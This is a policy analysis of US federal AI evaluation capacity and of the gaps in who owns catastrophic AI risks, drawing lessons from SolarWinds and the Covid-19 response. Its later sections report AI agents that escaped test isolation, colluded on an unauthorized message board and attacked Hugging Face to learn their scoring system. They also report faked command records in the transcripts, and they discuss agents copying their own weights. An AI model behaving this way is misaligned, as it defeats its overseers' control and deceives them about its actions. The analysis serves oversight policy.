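NIST wants to create 34 posts at the center. All but three would have salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. Kratsios told a House hearing that the people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty", according to FedScoop.

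Two of the new posts are for specialists in offensive hacking. No job title mentions biology, although the request includes testing for chemical and biological threats. A chemist could fill one of the two posts for physical scientists, but the center would probably have to borrow biologists.

Some federal agencies have special authority to hire technical experts without the usual competition among applicants, which saves months. They would still pay less than a frontier laboratory.

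The center can also borrow people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, universities, national laboratories and some nonprofits can lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension. Federal agencies can lend staff to one another as well. Borrowing is probably the quickest way to get people with security clearances, because a new employee may wait many months for one. But the lender can refuse, and borrowed experts eventually return to their employers. The 1970 act doesn't cover employees of AI companies, which avoids some conflicts of interest but excludes many of the most experienced people.

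NIST plans to spend less than a third of the $16 million increase on pay and benefits. Research contracts would take almost $3 million, other outside services $2.1 million and equipment $1.8 million. Contractors can write tests, as Scale AI did with DualChem, so the center's staff only need to know enough about each subject to judge the contractor's work.

For a closed model, the developer can supply the computing power by letting testers use the model on its servers. The center has to find or rent computers to run an open-weight model independently. National laboratories could help, though they also need their machines for other work.

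### What one evaluation needs

The center doesn't publish the cost of an evaluation, so any estimate needs assumptions. Suppose a developer offers a closed model for 30 days, the maximum under Order 14409. The center tests whether the model can hack or help make chemical or biological weapons, and whether it misbehaves as an agent.

| Resource | Assumed need | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People | Eight: a coordinator, three hacking specialists, two chemistry and biology specialists, two engineers | The engineers run the model and study its behavior as an agent |
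| Clearances | Three of the eight people | Some answers and threat information are secret |
| Computing | $50,000 | 1,000 tasks, ten attempts at each, $5 per attempt |
| Time | Six weeks | One to prepare, about four to test, one to write up the results |

A full evaluation that takes eight people six weeks uses 48 person-weeks. If 11 of the estimated 17 staff work on evaluations for 44 weeks a year, they have 484 person-weeks, enough for about ten full evaluations. A narrower test that takes four people three weeks would use 12 person-weeks, so the center could run about 40 of those instead.

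The center's record is between these two figures. It signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month. Many were probably narrow.

NIST's own target is much lower, but it covers only published reports on frontier models. NIST expects to publish four in 2027 without the increase and eight with it. The request includes $5 million for research and published evaluations, but two months after the administration submitted it, White House officials told the center to stop publishing evaluations.

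If each of the five developers released four important models a year, the center would need to run 20 full evaluations but could manage about half. One evaluation would occupy eight of the 11 testers, so if two models arrived in the same month, the center would have to delay the second evaluation or make it less thorough.

Adding 25 full-time workers in the same proportions would raise capacity to about 25 full evaluations a year, enough to cover the assumed demand if the center could fill the posts. But security clearances could limit capacity. With only three cleared specialists, the center could complete about seven evaluations a year, however much money it had for other staff.

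Computing is a smaller expense in this example, at $500,000 for ten evaluations, or about 5 percent of the center's budget. The cost could rise quickly if testers let agents work for days at a time, because many long attempts would cost more than $5 each.

### Should the money follow the mandate?

The argument for a bigger budget is that officials want rapid tests of American and foreign models in several subjects, and the center probably can't do them all thoroughly with 17 people. Obernolte told the July hearing that the center would eventually need about $100 million a year. He cited OpenAI's disclosure that week of the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that the work was urgent.

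At the cost per worker in NIST's request, $100 million would pay for about 155 people, nine times the estimated current staff. The center couldn't hire that many quickly. Even for 34 new posts, NIST assumes that a quarter of the salary money will go unspent in the first year because the posts take time to fill. The requested $27 million seems a more sensible start.

The administration proposed cutting NIST's biotechnology budget by 35 percent in 2027, but in November the White House gave NIST the new job of testing DNA screening systems. Unless Congress rejects the cut or provides separate funds, NIST will have to take people from other work to do the testing.

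The opposing argument is that the NSA and the Defense Department already have cleared experts, secure buildings and powerful computers. Duplicating these at Commerce would be expensive, and Commerce would compete with those agencies for the same few specialists. On this view, the center can stay small, deal with the companies and leave the difficult tests to those agencies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, check models for the government. These centers already have secure facilities, technical staff and Defense Department contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

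But the proposal also responds to a weakness in the classified system, where nobody outside the NSA can check the agency's decisions on covered models. The research centers would help, although they too depend on the Defense Department for work. Their cited experience is in AI and cybersecurity, so they might not help much with biology.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An agency that does classified work has little reason to spend its testing budget on those risks. It also can't easily publish its results, which a hospital would need to see when choosing a model.

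The two kinds of agency can share some work. The center didn't need a large staff of its own to produce, with the NSA and CISA, ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act without instructions during training or testing. The three published the practices on October 16, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

Commerce has little reason to duplicate the NSA's hacking tests as long as the NSA shares its results. Hiring civilian specialists in biology and agent behavior is much easier to justify, because no public order currently directs a classified agency to test commercial models in either area.

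## What divided responsibility did in cybersecurity and biodefense

Several departments already shared responsibility for cybersecurity and biodefense before the first frontier models appeared. In May 2018, John Bolton, then President Trump's national security adviser, abolished the White House post that coordinated cybersecurity and closed the White House unit for pandemics. A Russian hacking campaign and Covid-19 tested these arrangements in 2020, and the two cases give some evidence of how much a coordinator matters.

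### Who answers a cyberattack

Federal cybersecurity work developed inside agencies that had other jobs, such as the NSA and the FBI. The Defense Department created Cyber Command in 2009 and put the NSA's director in charge. Homeland Security defended civilian agencies and advised companies, while the sector agencies helped the industries they knew. The Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2020) counts 23 federal bodies with a role in national cybersecurity.

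Some of these divisions had good reasons. Many Americans don't want a spy agency watching domestic networks, and a hacked company may speak more freely to people who aren't gathering evidence for a prosecution. But the company had to work out which agency to contact. MeriTalk reports that Lisa Monaco, President Obama's homeland security adviser, said companies and citizens too often asked, "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?"

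Obama's *Presidential Policy Directive* (White House, 2016), known as PPD-41, named a lead agency for each part of the response to a significant cyberattack. The Justice Department, through the FBI, leads the investigation and the effort to stop the attackers. Homeland Security leads the technical help for victims and the search for others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) leads the intelligence work. A notice about the directive, quoted in Government Technology, compares a cyber incident to arson and the people who give technical help to firefighters.

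In a serious case, the lead agencies meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Any two of the agencies that regularly take part in White House cyber policy meetings can call for one. The first agency to learn of an incident must quickly tell the others concerned. But the directive doesn't change any agency's powers, and each department keeps control of its own people, so a lead agency can organize the work but can't order another department to do it.

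### The coordinator's post

Obama put a policy committee above these groups and under the White House Cybersecurity Coordinator "or an equivalent successor", according to the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). Bolton abolished the coordinator's post less than two years later. His staff said this would streamline decisions because the National Security Council already had senior directors for cyber policy.

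The White House published a cyber strategy that September and a plan for carrying it out in June 2019. The plan had 191 activities, 35 of them in the top tier. GAO's figures show that ten bodies held 48 lead or co-lead roles in those 35 activities, so some activities had more than one lead. The plan didn't include goals and timelines for 46 of the 191 activities or list resources for 160. Council staff told GAO that a senior director had taken over the coordinator's duties, but didn't describe them. GAO couldn't establish which official would hold departments accountable for doing their part.

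Congress had meanwhile set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose 14 members included legislators, executive branch officials and outside experts. It published its report on March 11, 2020. That July, three commissioners explained its reasoning to a House committee in *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act* (Langevin, Gallagher and Spaulding, 2020). They said that the White House had no consistent leadership on cybersecurity and that the government had no coherent strategy. Without consistent leadership, they said, cybersecurity rose and fell in priority and Congress had trouble overseeing it.

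The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) considered a new cabinet department but decided that building one would take too long and delay more urgent improvements. It instead wanted a stronger CISA and a National Cyber Director, and said its goal was not to add "new and duplicative roles and organizations". It wanted the director's post established by law because presidents had changed the rank of the cyber coordinator at will and sometimes left the job empty. Senate confirmation would make the post more permanent and let Congress question whoever held it.

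The commissioners also thought a director without power over money would have little success getting departments to compromise. They proposed that the director certify whether each department's budget request fitted the national strategy, and review any transfer that changed a cybersecurity program's funding by more than 5 percent. Departments would still have run their own operations.

Congress created the post in January 2021, with up to 75 staff and weaker budget powers than the commission had wanted. The Senate confirmed the first director, Chris Inglis, that June, 37 months after Bolton abolished the old post. The SolarWinds breach happened during that gap.

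### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in Orion's updates, so customers installed a back door when they updated the software. Almost 18,000 customers could have received an infected update, but the company estimated that the intruders exploited fewer than 100. A White House official said nine federal agencies were among those compromised, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The dates below come from that report and the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

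| Date | Who | What they saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 or later | Russian intelligence | Broke into SolarWinds' network |
| February 2020 | Russian intelligence | Began putting malicious code into a file used in Orion updates |
| Late March to early June 2020 | SolarWinds | Offered the infected updates without knowing it |
| 2020 | US Trustee Program, Justice Department | Reported suspicious activity to SolarWinds, which couldn't find the cause |
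| 2020 | Palo Alto Networks, a security company | Reported suspicious activity separately, with the same result |
| November 2020 | Mandiant, a security company | Found evidence of the campaign |
| December 12, 2020 | Mandiant | Told SolarWinds about the malicious code |
| December 13, 2020 | CISA | Ordered civilian agencies to disconnect affected systems |
| December 16, 2020 | CISA, FBI and ODNI | Announced a coordination group |
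| January 5, 2021 | The group, with the NSA | Said the attackers were probably Russian |
| April 15, 2021 | CISA, FBI and NSA | Named the Russian foreign intelligence service |

None of the agencies in charge of cybersecurity discovered the campaign. The first known federal warning came from the US Trustee Program, which oversees bankruptcy cases. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the Justice Department said it had told CISA about the suspicious activity at the time, while an NSA spokesperson was frustrated that the department hadn't told the NSA too. The NSA might have recognized Russian methods that the Trustee Program and a software company didn't.

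A White House coordinator probably wouldn't have caught the breach. A report of one odd server in a bankruptcy office is unlikely to reach the president's staff. SolarWinds had both early reports and still didn't find the malicious code. The NSA generally can't monitor networks inside the United States, and its director, Paul Nakasone, told senators in March 2021 that foreign hackers exploited this blind spot by operating from American servers. CISA's detection system looked mainly for known attacks, and this one was new.

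The response, by contrast, was quick once Mandiant had explained what was wrong. CISA issued its order within a day, and the coordination group formed three days later. PPD-41 had already decided who would lead each part of the response, so the agencies didn't have to negotiate that during the emergency. Officials from three of the four main agencies told GAO that the group's regular meetings, daily at first, improved coordination.

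The group couldn't remove the barriers between its members. An ODNI official said sharing was slow because information had different classification levels and staff had to pass it on by hand. A CISA official had trouble sharing what law enforcement provided. Both wanted a common channel other than email.

Agencies also lacked evidence of what the intruders had done. The intruders had been inside for months, but some agencies kept network logs for only 90 or 180 days and some kept none. Six of 23 civilian agencies told CISA they didn't have enough data to work out what had happened on their networks. Better coordination couldn't have recovered the missing logs. In the month of the SolarWinds disclosure, GAO reported that none of 23 agencies had fully adopted basic practices for managing risks from technology suppliers. GAO's *Federal Government Needs to Urgently Pursue Critical Actions* calls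 the new director's post essential but lists these supplier risks among the problems the post left unsolved.

President Biden ordered Homeland Security to create a Cyber Safety Review Board and have it review SolarWinds first. The board didn't exist until 2022, and it then studied the Log4j flaw instead. It never published a review of SolarWinds. The White House did its own review within months, but GAO couldn't publish its full contents.

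### Biodefense before Covid-19

Health, Agriculture, Homeland Security and Defense divided responsibility for biodefense in a similar way. In October 2015 the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a private group led by former senator Joe Lieberman and former Homeland Security secretary Tom Ridge, published *A National Blueprint for Biodefense*. The panel found that biodefense had no central leader, no comprehensive plan and no single budget.

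Its first recommendation, out of 33, was to put the vice president in charge of biodefense. The panel reasoned that cabinet secretaries would cooperate with someone who could speak for the president. However, a vice president has many other duties and may have no interest in the subject. The panel also wanted departments to submit a unified biodefense budget, so that Congress could see where two of them were paying for the same thing or where nobody was paying.

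Congress required a national biodefense strategy in 2016, and Trump issued one in September 2018. He put the health secretary, not the vice president, at the head of a steering committee of cabinet members. The health secretary could chair a meeting with the defense secretary but couldn't redirect the Defense Department's money. GAO reviewed the arrangement in February 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading, and found that the departments had no clear process for making joint decisions. They had begun to compile what each did and spent, but hadn't settled how to move resources between departments or who could order such a move.

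The White House unit that Bolton closed was created after the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left, and Bolton moved some of its staff into a directorate that also handled weapons proliferation. Beth Cameron, who had run the unit under Obama, wrote in March 2020 that its closure had left nobody at the White House whose main job was to prepare for pandemics. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied that the expertise was still there and that the old structure had been bloated. Both may be right, since the experts could have stayed while pandemic preparedness lost priority.

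From January to August 2019, Health ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion with other federal agencies and twelve states. The participants responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic that began in China. They didn't know whether Health or the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, was in charge, and they ran short of money and supplies. Health finished a draft report on these problems in October 2019.

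### The Covid-19 response

The same confusion followed in the real pandemic. On January 29, 2020, the White House announced a task force under Health Secretary Alex Azar. On February 26 Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge, and in mid-March FEMA took over operations from Azar's department, the second change of lead in about seven weeks. Pence's appointment was roughly what the Blue Ribbon panel had recommended, but it came after the outbreak had started, when he had no time to build a plan or a budget.

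Testing went wrong for a different reason. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent test kits to state laboratories in early February, but many laboratories found that the kits didn't work properly. Hospitals and universities could make their own tests, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required them to get emergency authorization first and didn't relax that rule until February 29. The country therefore had very few usable tests for most of February.

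The CDC and the FDA are both part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary was leading the response for most of that time. He had legal authority over both agencies, which coordinators usually lack, so the division of responsibility between departments can't explain the delay. The CDC had made a faulty product, and the FDA enforced a rule that kept others from replacing it. Giving a single department all the work wouldn't have fixed either problem.

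Vaccine development went much better, even though two departments shared it. In May 2020 the administration launched Operation Warp Speed, which Health and Defense ran together. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, was its chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna managed operations and logistics. They had billions of dollars and could pay to develop several vaccines at once and to manufacture them before anyone knew whether they worked. The FDA authorized two vaccines that December. Earlier research on coronaviruses helped a great deal, so the organization doesn't deserve all the credit, but sharing the work between departments didn't prevent success.

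In January 2022, the Government Accountability Office added the Department of Health and Human Services' leadership in public health emergencies to its list of the government's high-risk areas. It cited failures going back more than a decade, including unclear roles for federal, state and other partners.

### Empty offices

In December 2022 Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, a permanent White House office whose director the president appoints without Senate confirmation. It opened the next summer under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and doctor. The law required the office to exist but couldn't make the president use it. After Trump returned in 2025, he put Gerald Parker in charge of biosecurity on the National Security Council staff instead. Parker left that July, and by then the pandemic office had reportedly lost all or nearly all of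 its staff.

The National Cyber Director's post has also been vacant, but it was filled each time. Inglis resigned in February 2023, and GAO noted that an acting official was still doing the job that July. The Senate confirmed a successor in December. The post again lacked a confirmed director from January 2025 until August, when the Senate approved Sean Cairncross. The difference between the two offices fits the Solarium commissioners' argument for Senate confirmation, but two cases can't prove it, and Trump may simply have cared more about hacking than about pandemics.

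A statute seems to improve planning only modestly. GAO judges national strategies by six characteristics. The 2018 cyber strategy and its plan fully covered three. The 2023 strategy and the plan written by the new director's office covered four, according to GAO's *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024).

Control over money seems to matter more than titles. Slaoui and Perna could pay for what they wanted done, while Azar, as chair of the biodefense committee, and the lead agencies under PPD-41 had to persuade other departments to spend their own money. Neither case tests the Solarium's budget certification, because Congress didn't adopt it in full. Certification would also only let a director object to a budget request, which is less useful in a crisis than having money to spend.

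Exercises are cheap and can find weaknesses. Through Crimson Contagion, Health's staff found the confusion over FEMA's role months before Covid-19, but the departments still hadn't settled it when the virus arrived. Someone needs the authority to make departments fix what an exercise uncovers. The Solarium commissioners wanted the National Cyber Director to work with departments on preparing and running such exercises, which would at least have given one office a reason to follow up.

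### When several agencies helped

Both cases also show the advantages of having several organizations look at the same problem. Mandiant, Palo Alto Networks, the Trustee Program and the security firm Volexity had all seen signs of the Russian campaign by the time it became public. Krebs on Security (2020) reports that Volexity had seen the same intruders get past two-factor authentication. If the government had allowed only one agency to investigate such attacks, it might have learned of this one even later.

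In March 2021, Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The White House later blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security. CISA ordered civilian agencies to patch or disconnect their servers, and all 23 that GAO examined did so. But patching didn't remove back doors that intruders had already installed, and CISA's order didn't cover private companies. The FBI removed some of those back doors from private servers under a 2021 warrant. Neither agency had the power both to order civilian agencies to patch and to clean private servers.

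The agencies also learned from SolarWinds to include companies in the coordination group. About ten private partners joined the Exchange group as formal members, while the SolarWinds group had none. Officials said the companies helped show how far the attack had spread. SC Magazine reported that CISA, the FBI and others then used much the same methods to respond to Log4j.

In late February 2020, after the CDC had struggled with problems in its COVID-19 test kits for about two weeks, an FDA official visited its Atlanta laboratories and found poor practices that could have contaminated the kits. Around the same time, researchers in Seattle used their own test on samples from a flu study, without federal approval, and found that the virus was already spreading locally. The second opinion was useful in both cases because it came from people who hadn't made the original mistake and had access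 to the laboratory or the samples.

The NSA lacked access in the summer of 2020. Four observers are no better than one if they don't share what they see. This also applies to Commerce's testing center and the NSA, which have no known duty to share their results on AI models with each other.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Private companies held the key knowledge in the SolarWinds case, as they do with frontier models. But Mandiant had good reasons to warn others, because it sells security and had found the intruders after they broke into its own systems. An AI developer that reports a dangerous ability in its own model may lose sales. Biodefense is less similar to frontier AI. Any hospital doctor can take a sample from a patient, and state laws require doctors to report many diseases, but officials can examine an unreleased closed model only if its developer lets them.

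PPD-41 would still be useful in an AI accident such as an agent breaking into a hospital's network. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers computers or information, and the definition doesn't require a human attacker. The FBI, CISA and ODNI would have the same roles as in an ordinary attack, though the directive doesn't name anyone to deal with the agent's developer. It wouldn't apply to a model that explained how to make a pathogen, unless that also endangered someone's network.

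The speed of AI development makes slow reform riskier. Fifteen months passed between the Solarium report and the confirmation of the first National Cyber Director, which is fast for Congress. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's freely downloadable models were about eight months behind the leading American ones. If that gap holds for downloadable models generally, an ability that only the leading American model had when a commission reported could appear in a downloadable one well before the new director took office. A president can name leads in a directive much sooner, as Obama did. The Super Intelligence Force is a quick measure of this kind, but Trump set it up for only 120 days.

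The largest difference between these fields and frontier AI is in legal power. CISA could order civilian agencies to disconnect Orion the day after Mandiant's warning, and the FDA could keep faulty tests off the market. No federal regulator has comparable authority over frontier models in general. Naming a lead agency for AI incidents would achieve less than PPD-41 did for cyber incidents, because the bodies it coordinated would mostly have to ask the developer for help.

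Binding power also has risks. The FDA's authorization rule, which was meant to protect patients from bad tests, left many of them without a test in February 2020. A regulator that had to approve every AI model could likewise delay a tool that defenders needed to fix their software. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the regulator suspend its own rules in an emergency and requiring it to rehearse that decision.

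Agencies can hold rehearsals without waiting for Congress. In June 2024 CISA ran the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with other agencies and AI companies. Another exercise could start with a runaway AI agent in a hospital and have the participants find out who calls the developer, who can get a warrant and who tells the other agencies. To avoid repeating what happened after Crimson Contagion, the White House would have to name an official beforehand to fix any problems the exercise reveals, and set a deadline.

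## Which catastrophic risks no department owns

Such an exercise could be based on the July 2026 attack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the hosting company Hugging Face. The government's response shows where officials had a duty to act and where they could only make requests. Three hypothetical cases raise other problems: a model found before release to be capable of helping design a pathogen, a theft of model weights, and a dangerous model that its developer uses only in-house.

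### Gaps and overlaps

There is a gap if no federal body has both the duty and the power to take a necessary step. Both are needed because an agency without the power can only ask for cooperation, while one without the duty can leave the problem to somebody else.

Overlap is useful when two bodies check the same thing independently, but harmful when each waits for the other to act or when they make conflicting demands on the same company.

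In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government against reformers who saw it only as waste. Engineers put backup parts in aircraft because, if each of *n* parts fails with probability *p* and the failures are independent, all of them fail with probability *pⁿ*. Likewise, if two agencies each miss one dangerous model in ten and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if both rely on the same false information from a developer, the second agency adds no protection.

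Michael Ting, another political scientist, pointed out in 2003 that agencies also choose how hard to work. If two agencies each slacken because they rely on the other, and each then misses four dangerous models in ten, together they miss 16 percent, more than one careful agency would. In Ting's formal model, a second agency helps most when the agencies' goals differ from those of the president or Congress. By that reasoning, a second tester is most valuable when the first has a reason to go easy on a model, as the Defense Department might with one it wants to use.

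The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that Congress often gives several agencies related powers and that merging them is rarely practical. They recommended duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules and White House oversight. These tools coordinate existing powers, and agencies have few over frontier models.

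### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, the research organization METR later found that more than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, whose main purpose seems to have been to find out how the system that scored the agents worked.

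The attack did little damage. The agents reached Hugging Face's internal infrastructure, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to relate to hacking tests, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). How the attack unfolded was more worrying. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at CAISI who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, says it followed almost the same path as an attempted AI takeover would, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026). The agents took over the computers running their own evaluation, but he notes that they did not treat people as obstacles or try to take complete control.

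No federal agency had a duty to watch OpenAI's tests, and there is no public sign that any agency spotted the agents. The agents had used unauthorized message boards since May. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's own report also dates the behavior to more than two months before the breach. Yet Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people who say OpenAI didn't notice the attack until after the FBI had heard about it. Hugging Face did much of the investigation. Usage restrictions on AI models blocked its analysis of the attack, so its staff ran an open-weight model on their own machines. The Record says it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack otherwise.

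**Assessment.** Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. OpenAI also had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its understanding of the attack (OpenAI 2026). These overlapping reviews were useful, but OpenAI controlled the access. Senator Josh Hawley complained that the reviewers couldn't query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. METR also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked records of the agents' commands. Two agencies that relied on those transcripts could easily make the same mistake, which is Landau's problem of independence. No federal body is known to have published its own assessment.

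OpenAI decided which tests to stop. It had already paused another unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hawley says OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and recklessly let the evaluations continue, but METR didn't determine when OpenAI knew. Even if officials had known in June, none would have had clear authority to order a halt.

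Officials became much more active after the attack ended. Hawley's Senate subcommittee sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded answers by October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. He had to ask because no general federal statute gives those agencies a right to that information.

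The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. But FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had started the investigation before the attack, according to a Reuters source cited in CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says*. The FTC has authority over unfair or deceptive practices affecting consumers, and as of October 1 it had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Such investigations are a slow and indirect way to contain an agent.

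Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the main hacking statute, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. A jury convicted Robert Morris, who wrote the worm and released it on purpose. An appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access, but not the damage. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents isolated, so intent would be much harder to prove. Evidence that staff knew about the message boards would help prosecutors, but it wouldn't show that anyone meant to break into Hugging Face.

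These inquiries can also interfere with each other. Ferguson is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while serving as a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which wants companies to report incidents quickly and candidly. A company's lawyers will reasonably worry that the FTC could use a frank report to the force as evidence. The FTC reportedly planned to demand testimony from METR, which may make companies more cautious about inviting outside reviewers.

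The Justice Department's task force is supposed to keep the department's investigations from interfering with one another and to serve as its contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force can't coordinate the Senate or the eight state attorneys general who have sued OpenAI under consumer protection law.

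### A model that can help design a pathogen

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can design a more contagious virus. The government would find out only if the developer's own testers discovered this ability and told officials, or if the developer let CAISI test the model for it. CAISI could then only warn the developer. No public order assigns the Department of Health and Human Services, or any other body with enough biologists, to judge how serious the danger is.

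Commerce might still be able to stop the release. In its June letter to Anthropic, it invoked powers over emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act that it had never used before, according to an expert cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. That reasoning would apply at least as well to a model that designs viruses. However, export control experts doubt that the law covers remote access to a model. Commerce also doesn't have to use this power, and requiring licenses for foreigners wouldn't stop an American attacker unless the company withdrew the model altogether, as Anthropic did.

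The June episode was also a harmful overlap. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to deploy it, according to a person close to the company. Lutnick restricted the model three days after its release. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials may have learned something new in those three days, but if the account of the approval is right, a developer can't tell whose approval is final.

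### Stolen weights

Responsibility for a theft of model weights is clearer once someone discovers it. The FBI and the Justice Department are then responsible for responding, and the intelligence agencies are responsible abroad. But the developer usually has to notice the theft first, and the developer alone is responsible for protecting the weights.

After a model is stolen, officials could still limit the harm by preparing for what it can do. If it is good at hacking, Treasury's clearinghouse could speed up the most urgent software patches. But no single body is responsible for warning hospitals, DNA suppliers and vaccine makers if the stolen model is good at designing pathogens.

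An agent could also copy its own weights without a thief's involvement. Under the voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October, this is a "control incident" if the agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. According to National Law Review, if a spy's hidden instructions caused the copying, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the spy's attack is the primary cause. The agencies ask developers to voluntarily send details of control incidents to CAISSI and the NSA, but developers may have to report cyberattacks to CISA and law enforcement. A developer may need weeks to find out which kind of event occurred, so it would be safer to tell all of these bodies on the first day.

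### A model that stays in the company

A dangerous model can cause harm without going on sale. OpenAI said an internal research model not intended for public release was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack. Employees could also use such a model to build its successors or run important parts of the company, which would give it access to many systems.

Order 14409 counts its review period back from a model's release date, so it does little about a model that its developer has no plans to release, though the developer can still volunteer the model for testing. The FTC's consumer-protection powers are also poorly suited to a model with no customers.

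The main exception is the October practices. CISA said they were particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards and "other high-risk, non-public systems", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies advise developers to start or resume work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. This advice is sensible but leaves the decision to executives who may be racing their competitors.

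Export law is a partial exception. Lutnick's letter covered "deemed exports", which include giving controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. On its face, a similar letter could stop a developer's foreign employees from using an internal model, but American employees could still use it and the agents could keep running.

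California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but no federal department has a right to the same information.

### Who acts at each step

| Case | Detection | Assessment | Decision | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | No federal duty; victim did much of the work | FBI can investigate; METR came by invitation | OpenAI | FTC and Senate inquiries after the attack; no clear power to halt the tests | Gap during the attack, harmful overlap afterwards |
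| Model that helps design a pathogen | Developer, or CAISSI if invited | Nobody assigned | Developer | Commerce, if export law applies | Gap, with a risk of conflicting demands |
| Stolen weights | Developer; intelligence agencies may find out | FBI and intelligence agencies | FBI and Justice | Investigation and prosecution; nobody can recall the copy | Useful overlap after a theft, gap in prevention |
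| Dangerous internal model | Developer | CAISSI, if invited | Developer | Commerce might restrict foreign staff | Gap at every step |

One might expect loss of control and internal use to have no owner, and the table mostly supports this for internal use. Several agencies deal with cyber risks, but they get involved late. Axios reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, OpenAI's models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, so agencies that get involved a month later are too late to help in the first few hours.

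Loss of control now gets a good deal of official attention, but none of these efforts gives any agency both the duty and the power to stop an AI agent. There is a federal definition of loss of control and a White House study, two agencies want reports, and an official is designing an early warning system. NIST is also considering guidance on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions by AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

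No department is responsible for judging whether a model poses a biological danger before its release. This gap is easy to miss because many departments work on biosecurity.

### A new agency or a lead department

If a single agency were responsible for every frontier model, no official could treat the agents at OpenAI as another agency's responsibility. The agency could employ hackers, biologists and specialists in agent behavior under one director, and inspect internal models as well as products. Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September that he would introduce a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

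Building such an agency would probably take years, and it would still need the FBI and the intelligence agencies to investigate thefts of model weights. It would also concentrate mistakes, because if its biologists wrongly cleared a model, other departments might have no reason to check. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar complaint about the NSA director's double role under Order 14409.

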